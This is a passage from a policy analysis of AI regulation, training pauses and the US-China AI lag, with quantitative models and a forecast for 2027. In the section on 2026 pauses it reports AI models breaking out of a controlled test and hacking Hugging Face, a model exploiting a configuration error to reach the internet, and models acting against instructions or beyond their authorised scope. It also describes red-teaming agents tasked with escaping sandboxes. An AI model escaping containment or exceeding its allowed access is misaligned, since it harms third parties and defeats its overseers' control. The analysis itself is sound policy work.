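Research on other industries gives some support to the idea that regulation burdens companies less than its opponents expect. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, which argues for stronger AI rules, cites a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato that found environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. But that research mostly concerns established industries whose companies compete over many years. A regulatory burden that has little effect on market share in those industries could still matter when one AI developer leads another by only a month.

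Graylin and Rosenwasser argue more specifically that the United States can regulate AI without falling behind China, because China already regulates it. China introduced rules for recommendation algorithms in 2021, for synthetic media in 2022 and for generative AI in 2023. Its regulator can fine, suspend or blacklist companies. Chinese developers have kept releasing strong models under these rules, so the two conclude that reviews before release can coexist with rapid progress.

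The evidence supports that conclusion for reviews like China's, but is much less informative about tougher ones. The Chinese rules focus heavily on content and apply to services offered to the public, so a developer can train and use a model privately without filing. An American rule that blocked models with dangerous hacking or biological skills could cause longer delays, because removing those skills might mean retraining the model. The number of filings doesn't show how long they took, or whether Chinese developers would have released models sooner without them.

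Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite Beijing's refusal of Nvidia's H200 chips as a sign that China isn't racing towards advanced AI at any cost. But Beijing was also protecting its chipmakers (see section 4), and a government that expected the race to last ten years might accept slower progress now to avoid depending on American suppliers later. The refusal is better evidence about how long Chinese officials expect the competition to last than about whether they would match American limits on AI.

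## Pauses and limits on training

Unlike the rules in section 9, a ban on training changes when a capability first exists. A six-month ban usually delays advanced AI by less than six months, because developers can keep buying chips and improving their methods while their large training runs are on hold.

### What a six-month pause delays

Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. A company starts a large training run every January and July, and each run takes three months. Then the government bans large runs from January through June.

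If the ban covers nothing else, the company loses its January run and never releases the model due in April. The July run starts on time, with the same chips and methods it would have had without the ban, so the October model is as good as it would have been. The ban therefore sets the company back only from April to October, when its best model is an older one.

If the government also stops algorithmic research, the company starts its July run with January's methods. Six months of progress would have made those methods 1.7 times as efficient. At 15-fold growth a year, making up that factor takes 2.4 months, so every later model arrives 2.4 months late. Stopping chip purchases but not research costs 3.6 months, and stopping everything costs the full six. In general,

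> lasting delay = length of pause × (p × ln c + q × ln a) ÷ (ln c + ln a)

where c and a are the yearly growth in compute and in algorithmic efficiency, and p and q are the shares of each that the pause prevents.

| What stops for six months | What continues | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Chip purchases and all research | About zero |
| Large runs and half of algorithmic progress | Chip purchases and the other half | 1.2 months |
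| Large runs and all algorithmic research | Chip purchases | 2.4 months |
| Large runs and chip purchases | Research | 3.6 months |
| Everything | Nothing | 6 months |

A real ban on large training runs would probably look most like the second row. Barnett found that researchers discovered about half of the methods in his catalogue with very little compute, but some methods have benefits that show up only in large models, and nobody could test those during the ban. If algorithms improve sixfold a year instead of threefold, stopping research delays progress by 3.2 months and stopping chip purchases delays it by 2.8.

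These are delays to the general schedule, but a capability that was due during the pause can arrive much later than the table suggests. In the example, any capability that would have first appeared in the April model arrives in October, six months late, even though the lasting delay is zero. So forecasting one capability requires a guess at when it was due, as well as the length of the pause.

### Compute overhang

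A common objection to pauses rests on the same arithmetic. While training is restricted, developers build up unused capacity for a larger run, called a compute overhang. The first run after a six-month pause has 3.9 times as much effective compute as a run at the start of the pause. After a one-year pause it has 15 times as much, and after two years 225 times. Progress then comes in one jump, and nobody can study the models that would have come in between.

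Those models matter if the pause is meant for safety research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models weren't yet good enough at acting as agents or deceiving people to be worth studying. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares studying them to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. By the same reasoning, a pause that skips a generation of models leaves researchers without the best available models for studying the next generation.

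The overhang is probably smaller than the simple calculation implies, because developers learn some things only from large runs. Clusters of tens of thousands of chips break down in ways that small ones don't, and rules fitted to small models can be wrong for large ones, as OpenAI's first rule for dividing compute between model size and data was. A company that jumps straight to a run 15 times larger might well find that the run fails, and a failed three-month run would add three months to the delay.

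Chip purchases also depend on revenue and investors' confidence, and both might fall during a long pause. If compute grew threefold instead of fivefold during a one-year pause, the developer would end up 2.3 months behind schedule. Missing a generation of models also slows research a little, because models now help with it. If the lost April model would have made algorithmic research 20% faster until October, going without it would delay the developer by about half a month.

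However, a pause on large training runs might speed up algorithmic research, because chips that can't be used for large runs are free for small experiments. This could leave a larger overhang, and so a larger jump in capabilities when the pause ends. A government could avoid the jump by raising the permitted size of runs gradually after the pause, but the restriction would then last longer. I'd guess that a one-year ban on only large runs is best modelled as a lasting delay of a few months.

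### What developers paused in 2026

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. The letter now has 1,386 signatures. The same month, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services that OpenAI has not named (Fortune, 2026).

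OpenAI responded by pausing research runs in which its frontier models could execute code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* says the company also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while smaller training continued. OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* (2026) says the large run started on 28 August.

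Anthropic found that its own models had taken real-world actions against instructions during tests. Its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. The incidents alone seem enough to explain both companies' pauses, though some people in the industry credited the employees' letter, according to Fortune (2026).

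In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments so it could fix the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days. Late in September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving a finished model affects who can use it (see section 9) but doesn't by itself delay the next one.

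The longest pause, which Anthropic announced on 30 November, moved the start of initial training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that smaller research projects continue and that Amodei will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January.

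| Developer | What stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Smaller training and evaluations | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Smaller training and evaluations | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments | Lower-risk training | Several weeks |
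| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Safety and security work | 11 days |
| Anthropic, winter | Initial training of its next frontier model | Smaller research projects | At least 6 weeks |

As far as outsiders know, none of these pauses stopped chip deliveries. OpenAI's two pauses, of two weeks and 11 days, total 25 days. If they had stopped all of its algorithmic research, the lasting delay would be about 10 days, but some research clearly continued. The security work also took engineers' time, which may have delayed research more than the pauses did. OpenAI mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figures.

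Anthropic's delay is similar. If the company adds chips and improves its methods at the usual rate, a training run that starts six weeks later can use about 37% more effective compute, so the next model should be late but slightly better. The staff moves could have a longer effect. Losing a tenth of its researchers for a year would delay the company by about a week, according to the calculation in section 9.

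#### Whether a rival gained

Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A rival could plausibly take first place in that time and hold it for a month or two, but no public evidence so far shows that a pause has allowed a company to do this. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" but doesn't say who benefited. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but this was so soon after OpenAI's pause that the release was probably well under way before it.

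Chinese developers don't seem to have gained either. By late November the best American model was well ahead of the best Chinese one on the Artificial Analysis index, but the new chip rule and the safeguards against distillation were also holding Chinese developers back. Two-week pauses are also far too short to show up on the index. A better test will come in the spring of 2027 or later, when Anthropic's delayed model is due to compete with whatever OpenAI and Google trained in the meantime.

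### Whether rivals slow down too

The limit from section 1 also applies to single companies, so one that pauses alone can't delay the arrival of advanced AI by more than its own lead. According to an article from Fudan University, Anthropic argued in a June 2026 report that a laboratory that stops while its competitors continue falls behind without achieving much for safety.

A halt by every American company could also slow Chinese developers, who rely partly on American progress. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that domestic limits would have this effect because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms and models to steal. They work at the AI Futures Project, which wants an international slowdown.

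By Section 8's estimates, the true American lead is roughly nine months now and would be roughly 13 if Chinese developers had only their own resources. If American developers paused all work for a while and then resumed at their old pace, the lead afterwards would depend on how fast Chinese developers progressed without new American models.

| Length of a complete American halt | Lead afterwards, if Chinese developers keep their present pace | Lead afterwards, if they fall back on their own resources |
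|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 7 months |
| 9 months | None | 4 months |
| 12 months | China leads by 3 months | 1 month |
| 18 months | China leads by 9 months | China leads by 5 months |

The last column shows the lead only after Chinese developers have learned what they can from models already on sale. Until then they would keep catching up as before, so the gap might shrink to three months during a six-month halt and then widen again.

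Partial limits use up less of the lead than a full pause. ChinaTalk points out that each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so American developers could give up a large share of their compute and lose less ground than people expect. By section 2's formula, giving up half would set them back about three months. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would shorten the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it, and that the country could therefore regulate without waiting for an agreement with China. That seems right for limits that cause a delay of a few months, provided the chip controls hold, because a follower with plenty of chips needs less help to catch up.

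### Why a race makes developers less careful

Two developers can both prefer a slower race and still not slow down. According to the employees' letter, each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the standard model of this problem.

In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of caution s between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams.

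Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and one is ahead by Δ. The trailing team could win by being slightly more than Δ less cautious than the leader. This would give it a payoff of about s − Δ, compared with s × (1 − e) if it lets the leader win. Undercutting stops being worthwhile once the leader's caution is down to Δ ÷ e, so

> leader's caution = Δ ÷ e, or 1 if that is smaller

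With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the leader's AI is safe only 20% of the time. If the teams minded losing to each other less (e = 0.4), it would be safe half the time. A larger lead also makes the leader more careful, which people who care mainly about safety use as an argument for chip controls.

If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a caution level of μ ÷ 2e, capped at 1. The table compares this with full knowledge for two teams with full enmity.

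| Maximum capability, μ | Risk of disaster if neither team knows | Risk of disaster if both know |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 42% |

A team that doesn't know how it compares with its rivals expects chance to settle most of the race, so cutting corners on safety seems not worth the risk. When two teams know they are nearly level, each knows that a small cut in safety would decide the winner. Knowing the teams' positions also makes a team with a big lead more careful, but in this model the added danger from close races outweighs that benefit.

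OpenAI now publishes how its models' perplexity (how badly they predict text, so lower is better) has changed over time, a decision it announced in November as a step towards a shared measure of progress. The model suggests that showing rivals how close they are could make everyone less careful if companies keep racing. But companies that agree on limits need a measure like this to check that the others comply. The model doesn't include agreements, so it can't be used to tell which effect is larger.

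It also assumes one decision and one finish line. *To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and colleagues, models a race over many rounds, in which companies copy successful strategies. In this model, companies that ignore safety tend to win at society's expense when the prize can be won soon. When the prize is distant, society does better under some conditions if companies take more risks, so strict rules can do harm.

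*Mutually Assured Deregulation* disputes the idea that the AI race has a finish line. It rejects three assumptions made by countries that drop safeguards to gain speed: that a lead will last, that rules slow developers considerably, and that winning makes a country safer. Its main reason is that rivals catch up within months. In the terms of the earlier model, coming second does little harm, so e is small and the leader can be careful. But if AI speeds up AI research enough for a short lead to grow, the advantage of being first becomes larger and lasts longer. Amodei wrote in September that this process was already starting across the industry, so leads may not keep fading as they have.

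### Limits that both countries accept

The most detailed proposal for a joint halt is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and that if China paused too, someone else might catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They therefore want the two countries to lead a coalition that would eventually include nearly every country and could maintain the halt for decades.

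| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10^22 operations | Free |
| More than 16 H100-equivalents in one place | Only in monitored facilities |
| Research that advances AI towards superintelligence or helps people evade monitoring | Banned |
| Running existing models | Allowed |

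The upper limit is already below the computation used to train frontier models. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the agreement would ban another model trained on that scale. Governments would find existing chips through supply-chain records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers, then track every new one from the factory. The proposal acknowledges that the United States would give up its technological lead. Since every large developer could reach the cap, who builds advanced AI first would depend on methods, and the agreement restricts research on those too.

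The limits on hardware and training are reasonably well matched. At the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, 16 chips would need about six years to perform 10^24 operations. But a thousand chips would need only five weeks, and hiding a thousand is not obviously difficult. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

Better algorithms gradually weaken any fixed cap. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) cites estimates of algorithmic progress from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. For a model that needs 10^26 operations today, the table shows how long it would be until someone could train an equally capable one under the cap, or on 16 unmonitored chips.

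| Algorithmic progress per year | Until a run of 10^24 operations is enough | Until 16 H100s can do it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 4.2 years | 5.8 years |
| 6x | 2.6 years | 3.6 years |
| 16x | 1.7 years | 2.3 years |
| 60x | 1.1 years | 1.6 years |

The agreement's limits on research are meant to slow this progress. If they halved the rate of progress on a logarithmic scale, every figure in the table would double. The two fastest rates in the table are the catch-up rates from section 2, which may be too high for new capabilities.

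However, research is harder to monitor than chips. Barnett suggests regular interviews with researchers, and notes that few people can advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit them for a secret project without anyone noticing. But states may refuse to let rivals inspect classified programmes. If AI systems can do the research themselves, monitoring the researchers won't be enough.

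He also thinks some failures are almost impossible to reverse. Governments can lower a cap as algorithms improve, but they can't make people forget an algorithm, and no country could prove to another that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few, so a cap is much easier to enforce before anyone has trained the model it is meant to prevent.

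### Limits on capability and self-improvement

Amodei and OpenAI both prefer limits based on what a model can do. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that Amodei would let an expert agency block the training or deployment of models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He gives no values for the thresholds. OpenAI would set its thresholds partly by perplexity and would require developers to show that they can still monitor a model before it passes the first threshold.

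Better algorithms don't weaken a capability threshold the way they weaken a compute cap. However, a threshold is harder to enforce, because a regulator can count chips before a run starts but can't be sure what a model will be able to do until it is at least partly trained. Developers would have to test models during training and be willing to stop, and a rival could cheat by running the tests badly.

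Amodei also wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to help build its successor, except for safety work. If the new model made algorithmic research 50% faster than the old one did, a developer that waited 90 days would lose about 15 days of progress. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day version, which on the same assumption loses two or three days. These delays are small because today's models still only assist with research. If a new model made algorithmic research five times as fast, the 90-day wait would delay progress by more like 50 days, so the rule would slow developers more as self-improvement became more dangerous.

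### The case for pacing and the case against

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September 2026, after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make models safe and having outside evaluators confirm that they are. It does not include a halt to training. The laboratories gave up nothing by endorsing slower development, and Anthropic's six-week delay is so far the clearest action to follow.

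His argument rests on two developments in 2026. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack showed what a group of badly behaved agents would do. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

Opponents mostly cite competition with China. Fortune (2026) quotes David Sacks as writing that mandatory testing would "create long queues" and handicap the United States, because China would not adopt the same constraints. Queues for release would have little effect on the order in which countries build advanced AI, for the reasons in section 9. The objection is much stronger against a long halt to training. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

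The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Amodei is too reluctant to slow down. He believes the American lead is larger than Amodei thinks and that there are ways to manage the risk from China. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. The answer would show how much of their disagreement is about China and how much is about whether companies can build advanced AI safely. thezvi also doubts that the proposed tests and audits would stop a company determined to satisfy them only on paper.

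Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. If American developers stopped all development for a year, they would use up nearly all of their lead over China, even on the favourable assumption that China has to rely on its own resources. A two-year stop would last far longer than the lead. Tighter chip controls, which Amodei also supports, might add a few months to it. A pause of a year or two therefore needs China's agreement or a much bigger lead than the United States has now.

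## Combining the effects into a forecast

Suppose the leading American developers have 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese developers, distillation helps the Chinese developers as much as having four times as many chips would, and effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The table applies section 2's lag formula to these illustrative numbers. The 2027 forecast below starts from the measured lag instead.

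| Step | Leader's remaining advantage | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 16x | 12.3 months |
| Allow for distillation | 4x | 6.1 months |
| Also remove a quarter of the follower's compute | 5.3x | 7.4 months |
| Remove 45% instead of a quarter | 7.3x | 8.8 months |
| Remove 45% and all benefit from distillation | 29x | 14.9 months |

The two cuts match the Institute for Progress's estimates, reported by Hindustan Times, that rented chips provide nearly a quarter of China's compute and smuggled chips another fifth. Losing both sources would delay Chinese developers by less than three months, while losing distillation would delay them by six.

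### What the compute ratio has to include

This calculation subtracts rented and smuggled chips, so it works only if the ratio of 16 already counts them. ChinaTalk describes the figure as including rented chips, but it is unclear whether smuggled ones are included. If it left out both, the true ratio would be 16 × 0.55 = 8.8 and the present lag would be only 3.5 months. Removing the chips would then raise the lag to 6.1 months rather than 8.8 months. A present lag of 3.5 months is well below the average on Epoch's index, so either the 16 includes most of these chips or distillation is worth less than a factor of four.

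Other published ratios count different things. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of about 7. China's share includes chips made in China, but chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia presumably count as Malaysian. ChinaTalk's April total for China includes rented chips, so a forecaster can subtract rentals from it.

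The share removed should also be calculated from the chips that frontier developers use. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up about a third of Chinese compute in large clusters. Removing a third instead of a quarter raises the lag to 7.9 months.

### Chips that China already has

A data centre in Malaysia can cut off a Chinese customer within weeks, but better enforcement against smuggling only stops new chips and doesn't remove those already in China. Suppose China's stock of 100 chips would double each year, with smuggling supplying a fifth of the new chips. If smuggling ended today, China would have 180 chips after one year instead of 200, and 340 after two years instead of 400. These losses of 10% and 15% would add about half a month to China's lag after one year and 0.7 months after two.

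The 45% cut is therefore more than export controls could achieve by the end of 2027, unless most of the smuggled chips stopped working.

### Which input moves the answer most

The next table starts from the 7.4-month case and changes one input at a time, using ranges from earlier sections.

| Input | Starting value | Range | Resulting lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of distillation | 4x | 5x to 1.25x | 6.4 to 12.6 months |
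| Delay in learning the leader's secret methods | None | 0 to 9 months | 7.4 to 11.1 months |
| Yearly growth in effective compute | 15x | 30x to 9x | 5.9 to 9.1 months |
| Leader's compute advantage | 16x | 8x to 16x | 4.3 to 7.4 months |
| Follower's compute removed | 25% | 0 to 45% | 6.1 to 8.8 months |

The lag depends most on distillation and least on the share of compute removed, which is the input chip controls act on. The lag is under 2 months if every input is set to the end of its range that shortens it, and about 22 months if every input is set to the opposite end, which is too wide a range to be useful.

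But most of those combinations contradict the lag we can measure. It's better to start from the measured lag and use the formula only to estimate how it would change. If the follower loses a quarter of its compute, its lag grows by 1.3 months, whether the leader's advantage is 8-fold or 16-fold and however much distillation helps. That figure depends only on the growth rate, and ranges from 1.0 to 1.6 months across the growth rates in the table.

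### A forecast for the end of 2027

The forecast below is for the true, backward-looking lag. The adjustments are rough judgements based on earlier sections.

| | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| True lag at the end of 2026 | 9 months | 6 to 11 |
| Chinese compute grows more slowly than American | +1.5 | 0 to +4 |
| Chinese developers learn less from American models | +1 | 0 to +4 |
| AI speeds up the leader's research | +0.5 | 0 to +1 |
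| American developers slow down | −0.5 | −2 to 0 |
| True lag at the end of 2027 | 11.5 months | 8 to 16 |

The compute row combines rentals, smuggling and domestic production because they all add to the same stock of chips. If American compute grew fivefold during 2027 and Chinese compute threefold, the lag would grow by 2.3 months. The central estimate is lower than that because Chinese companies will find some substitutes. Moonshot, for example, is trying to rent more computing power in Europe, according to The Business Times.

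Domestic chips probably won't help much by then. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the AI computing capacity of the largest American one. The November rule also ended a self-certification route that let foreign factories make advanced chips for Chinese designers without a licence. ChinaTalk cites a *Financial Times* report that TSMC and Samsung have begun pausing shipments to ByteDance and Baidu, but leaves this out of its estimate of the rule's effect.

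Safeguards against distillation and later American releases share a row because both remove the same benefit. The range stops at four months because that is section 8's central estimate of the whole benefit, which is lower than the six months assumed in the illustration above. Chip controls may reduce that benefit too. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter controls, points out that developers need a minimum amount of compute to distil a model effectively.

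AI-driven research has a small effect here because a backward-looking lag reflects it slowly, as section 2 explained. If the leader's methods improved sixfold in 2027 and the follower's threefold, a nine-month lag would grow to 9.6 months, while the forward-looking lag would grow to about 12 months. For any date well after 2027, AI-driven research could outweigh everything else in the table.

Adding up all the low figures gives 4 months and all the high ones 20, but the estimates are unlikely to be all too high or all too low. If their errors were independent, the range would narrow to about 8 to 16 months. The true range is somewhat wider, because a government that enforces chip controls will probably also act against distillation. If American companies still hold models back for two months longer than Chinese ones do, the gap between public releases will be nine or ten months.

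An American halt or the theft of a frontier model's weights would change the forecast so much that each needs a separate scenario. A year-long halt would use up nearly all of an 11.5-month lead if Chinese developers kept their present pace. If China stole the weights, it would have that model at once but would still need chips to build the next one. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes a scenario in which China tries to catch up by stealing both secrets and weights but never fully closes the gap.

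A bell curve fitted to the range in the table would put the chance of China leading at the end of 2027 far below 1%. That is too low, because it leaves out the possibility of a long halt, theft or a surprising discovery. About 5% seems more reasonable.

The forecast is much less certain if advanced AI arrives later. China's planners expect to catch up in chip production in about ten years, according to Astral Codex Ten. AI Futures Project thinks the American lead would shrink to almost nothing by 2030 with weak enforcement, but could last until 2035 or later with strong enforcement.

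Most of these effects would hardly change when advanced AI first arrives, because they slow the developers behind the leader. Each year of extra secrecy delays the leader by perhaps a month, and pauses have so far delayed it by a few weeks at most. A forecast of January 2028 without any restrictions might therefore move to February or March.

### Two companies in one country

American developers don't need an export licence to buy chips at home, so the compute ratio between them depends on money and on how each company uses its chips. AI Futures Project estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute and OpenAI 5% to 10%. By the lag formula, Google should have been two to five months ahead of OpenAI. But in July 2026 it was behind OpenAI, Anthropic and the leading Chinese companies on the Artificial Analysis index. Google doesn't use all of its chips for AI, and a company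 that falls behind can raise money and lease more chips within a year.

Methods spread quickly too. According to AI Futures Project, companies hire researchers from rivals at higher salaries and then ask them about technical secrets. scaling01 found that OpenAI and Anthropic were on almost the same path on that index. The best starting point for a forecast is probably a lead of zero to three months between the top two companies, and the lead could change hands with each release.

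Suppose a company expects to reach a capability one month before its rival, and the standard deviation of the gap between their dates is three months. The company has about a 63% chance of being first. A six-week delay would cut that chance to 45%. So a delay like the one Anthropic announced in November could change which American company is likely to be first without much affecting the forecast for China.

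### Published forecasts and who made them

The table includes expectations from two analysts who spoke to VOA in December 2026. It also includes a June exchange on X between Elon Musk and Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie, which ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* and Hindustan Times both describe.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | American lead of 12 to 24 months in 2028 if Washington tightens controls, a few months if it doesn't | Competes with Chinese developers and wants the controls |
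| Musk | A Chinese model as capable as Anthropic's Fable in early 2027 | Runs an AI company that competes with Anthropic |
| Tang | Sooner than Musk thinks, before the end of 2026 | His company must keep raising money |
| AI Futures Project | China 3 to 6 months behind through 2028 | Wants an international slowdown |
| Kyle Chan, Brookings | The gap will widen in the near term | Researcher with no obvious commercial stake |
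| Paul Triolo, DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group | 2027 will be critical for showing whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs | Consultant, whose clients may have a stake |

Anthropic gives no probabilities for its two scenarios, so they are better evidence of what the company wants than of what it expects. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a 12-month lead requires a 15-fold advantage and a 24-month lead requires a 225-fold one. Anthropic cites a study which estimates that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times China's compute. That alone would produce a lead of between ten and eleven months. For a 24-month lead, better methods would have to multiply the advantage by about another 20 times. Anthropic argues that extra compute leads to better methods, particularly once AI does more of the research, but 20-fold is a lot to gain by 2028.

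Some of the conditions in Anthropic's May paper have since come closer to being met. The US government restricted rentals, and American developers made distillation harder. The forecast of 11.5 months is just below Anthropic's favourable range.

The AI Futures Project's shorter lag depends on China pooling its chips. The project assumes a single Chinese effort gets 10% of the world's advanced compute and the leading American company has 15% to 20%. With those shares, the lag formula gives a gap of only two or three months. At the end of 2026 Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the start-ups still had separate chip supplies, which is a good reason to expect a longer lag.

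Musk's and Tang's forecasts were closer than they sounded in the exchange. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, so Tang's date implies a forward-looking lag of less than seven months, and Musk's implies one of about seven to nine months. In July scaling01 calculated that the trend in Chinese models would reach the score of Mythos Preview, which is close to Fable 5's, around 7 March 2027. The 90% range ran from 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027, so Tang's deadline was at the start of that range. scaling01 made this calculation before the rental rule and before Z.ai's GLM-5.5 fell behind schedule.

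According to eWeek, Tang had warned before the exchange with Musk that the gap might be widening because American companies had many unreleased models. He could be right both times, because a Chinese company could match Fable while falling further behind the models Anthropic uses internally.

### Forecasts that missed

*China is falling behind US in AI race, Chinese premier warned* (Mendoza, March 2024) reported that researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had told Premier Li Qiang that China faced "a serious lack of self-sufficiency". Chinese companies relied heavily on Meta's Llama models, chip controls were limiting them, and technology leaders feared a widening gap with the US. The researchers had a reason to stress China's weakness, because Li could send them more money.

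DeepSeek released V3 and R1 within the following ten months. Epoch AI estimates that China has trailed the United States by an average of seven months since 2023, and the gap has not steadily widened. The warning about reliance on American technology was fair, but the export controls withheld much less computing power than their text suggested.

Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* lists several reasons why chip controls didn't quickly affect China's best models, including Nvidia's modified chips for China and TSMC's dies for Huawei, which provided as much computing power as about a million H100s. News of the December 2024 memory controls also leaked in July, so Chinese companies had months to stockpile. Heim compares chips to production lines. A factory with fewer lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make as many copies or try as many new designs. Forecasters should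 therefore probably expect the controls to limit how many models China can run and how many experiments it can do before they affect its best models.

Others expected Chinese regulation to hold developers back. Mendoza also cites the journalist Michael Schuman, who argued in 2023 that a chatbot trained only on vetted text was unlikely to match foreign ones. But Chinese companies didn't train their best models only on vetted text, and many of those models learned from American models' answers.

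Heim's own forecast erred in the other direction. In May 2025, when he worked at the research organisation RAND, he wrote that China would probably match American models that year. But in December 2025 DeepSeek-V3.2 was about eight months behind on Epoch's index. Heim supports export controls, and he made this forecast while arguing that parity between individual models would matter less than America's larger stock of chips.

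Predicting that the lag would stay near its average would have been more accurate than either the 2024 warning or Heim's forecast. Analysts have expected tighter controls to widen the lag before, which is a reason to be cautious about the 11.5-month figure. Averaging 11.5 months with the current 9 gives a forecast of about 10 months.

### Common mistakes

- Counting the same leakage twice. ChinaTalk's estimate of about six months of compute delay already counts only the rented computing power that the rule actually stops. Taking off another 30% for leakage would wrongly cut it to about four.
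- Counting distillation twice. The catch-up rates in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* already reflect the help that followers get from the leader. At the 16-fold rate, dividing the compute gap by four for distillation as well would wrongly halve the predicted lag from 7.6 months to 3.8.
- Treating repeated reports as separate evidence. VOA's account of the delay to GLM-5.5 comes from Reuters, whose report relied on anonymous sources. Reading the story in several newspapers shouldn't make anyone more confident in it.
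- Forecasting test scores when the question is about capability. Scores on a test with a maximum eventually converge, as Fogelson and colleagues proved, so a forecast that Chinese models will score within 1% of American ones could come true while the lag in months grows.
- Leaving the target vague. Hindustan Times says that Musk and Tang were discussing a match for Fable, while ChinaTalk says that Tang meant Mythos. Neither account names a test that would settle who was right. A forecast about who leads should name the model to beat, the test and the deadline, and say whether an unreleased model counts.
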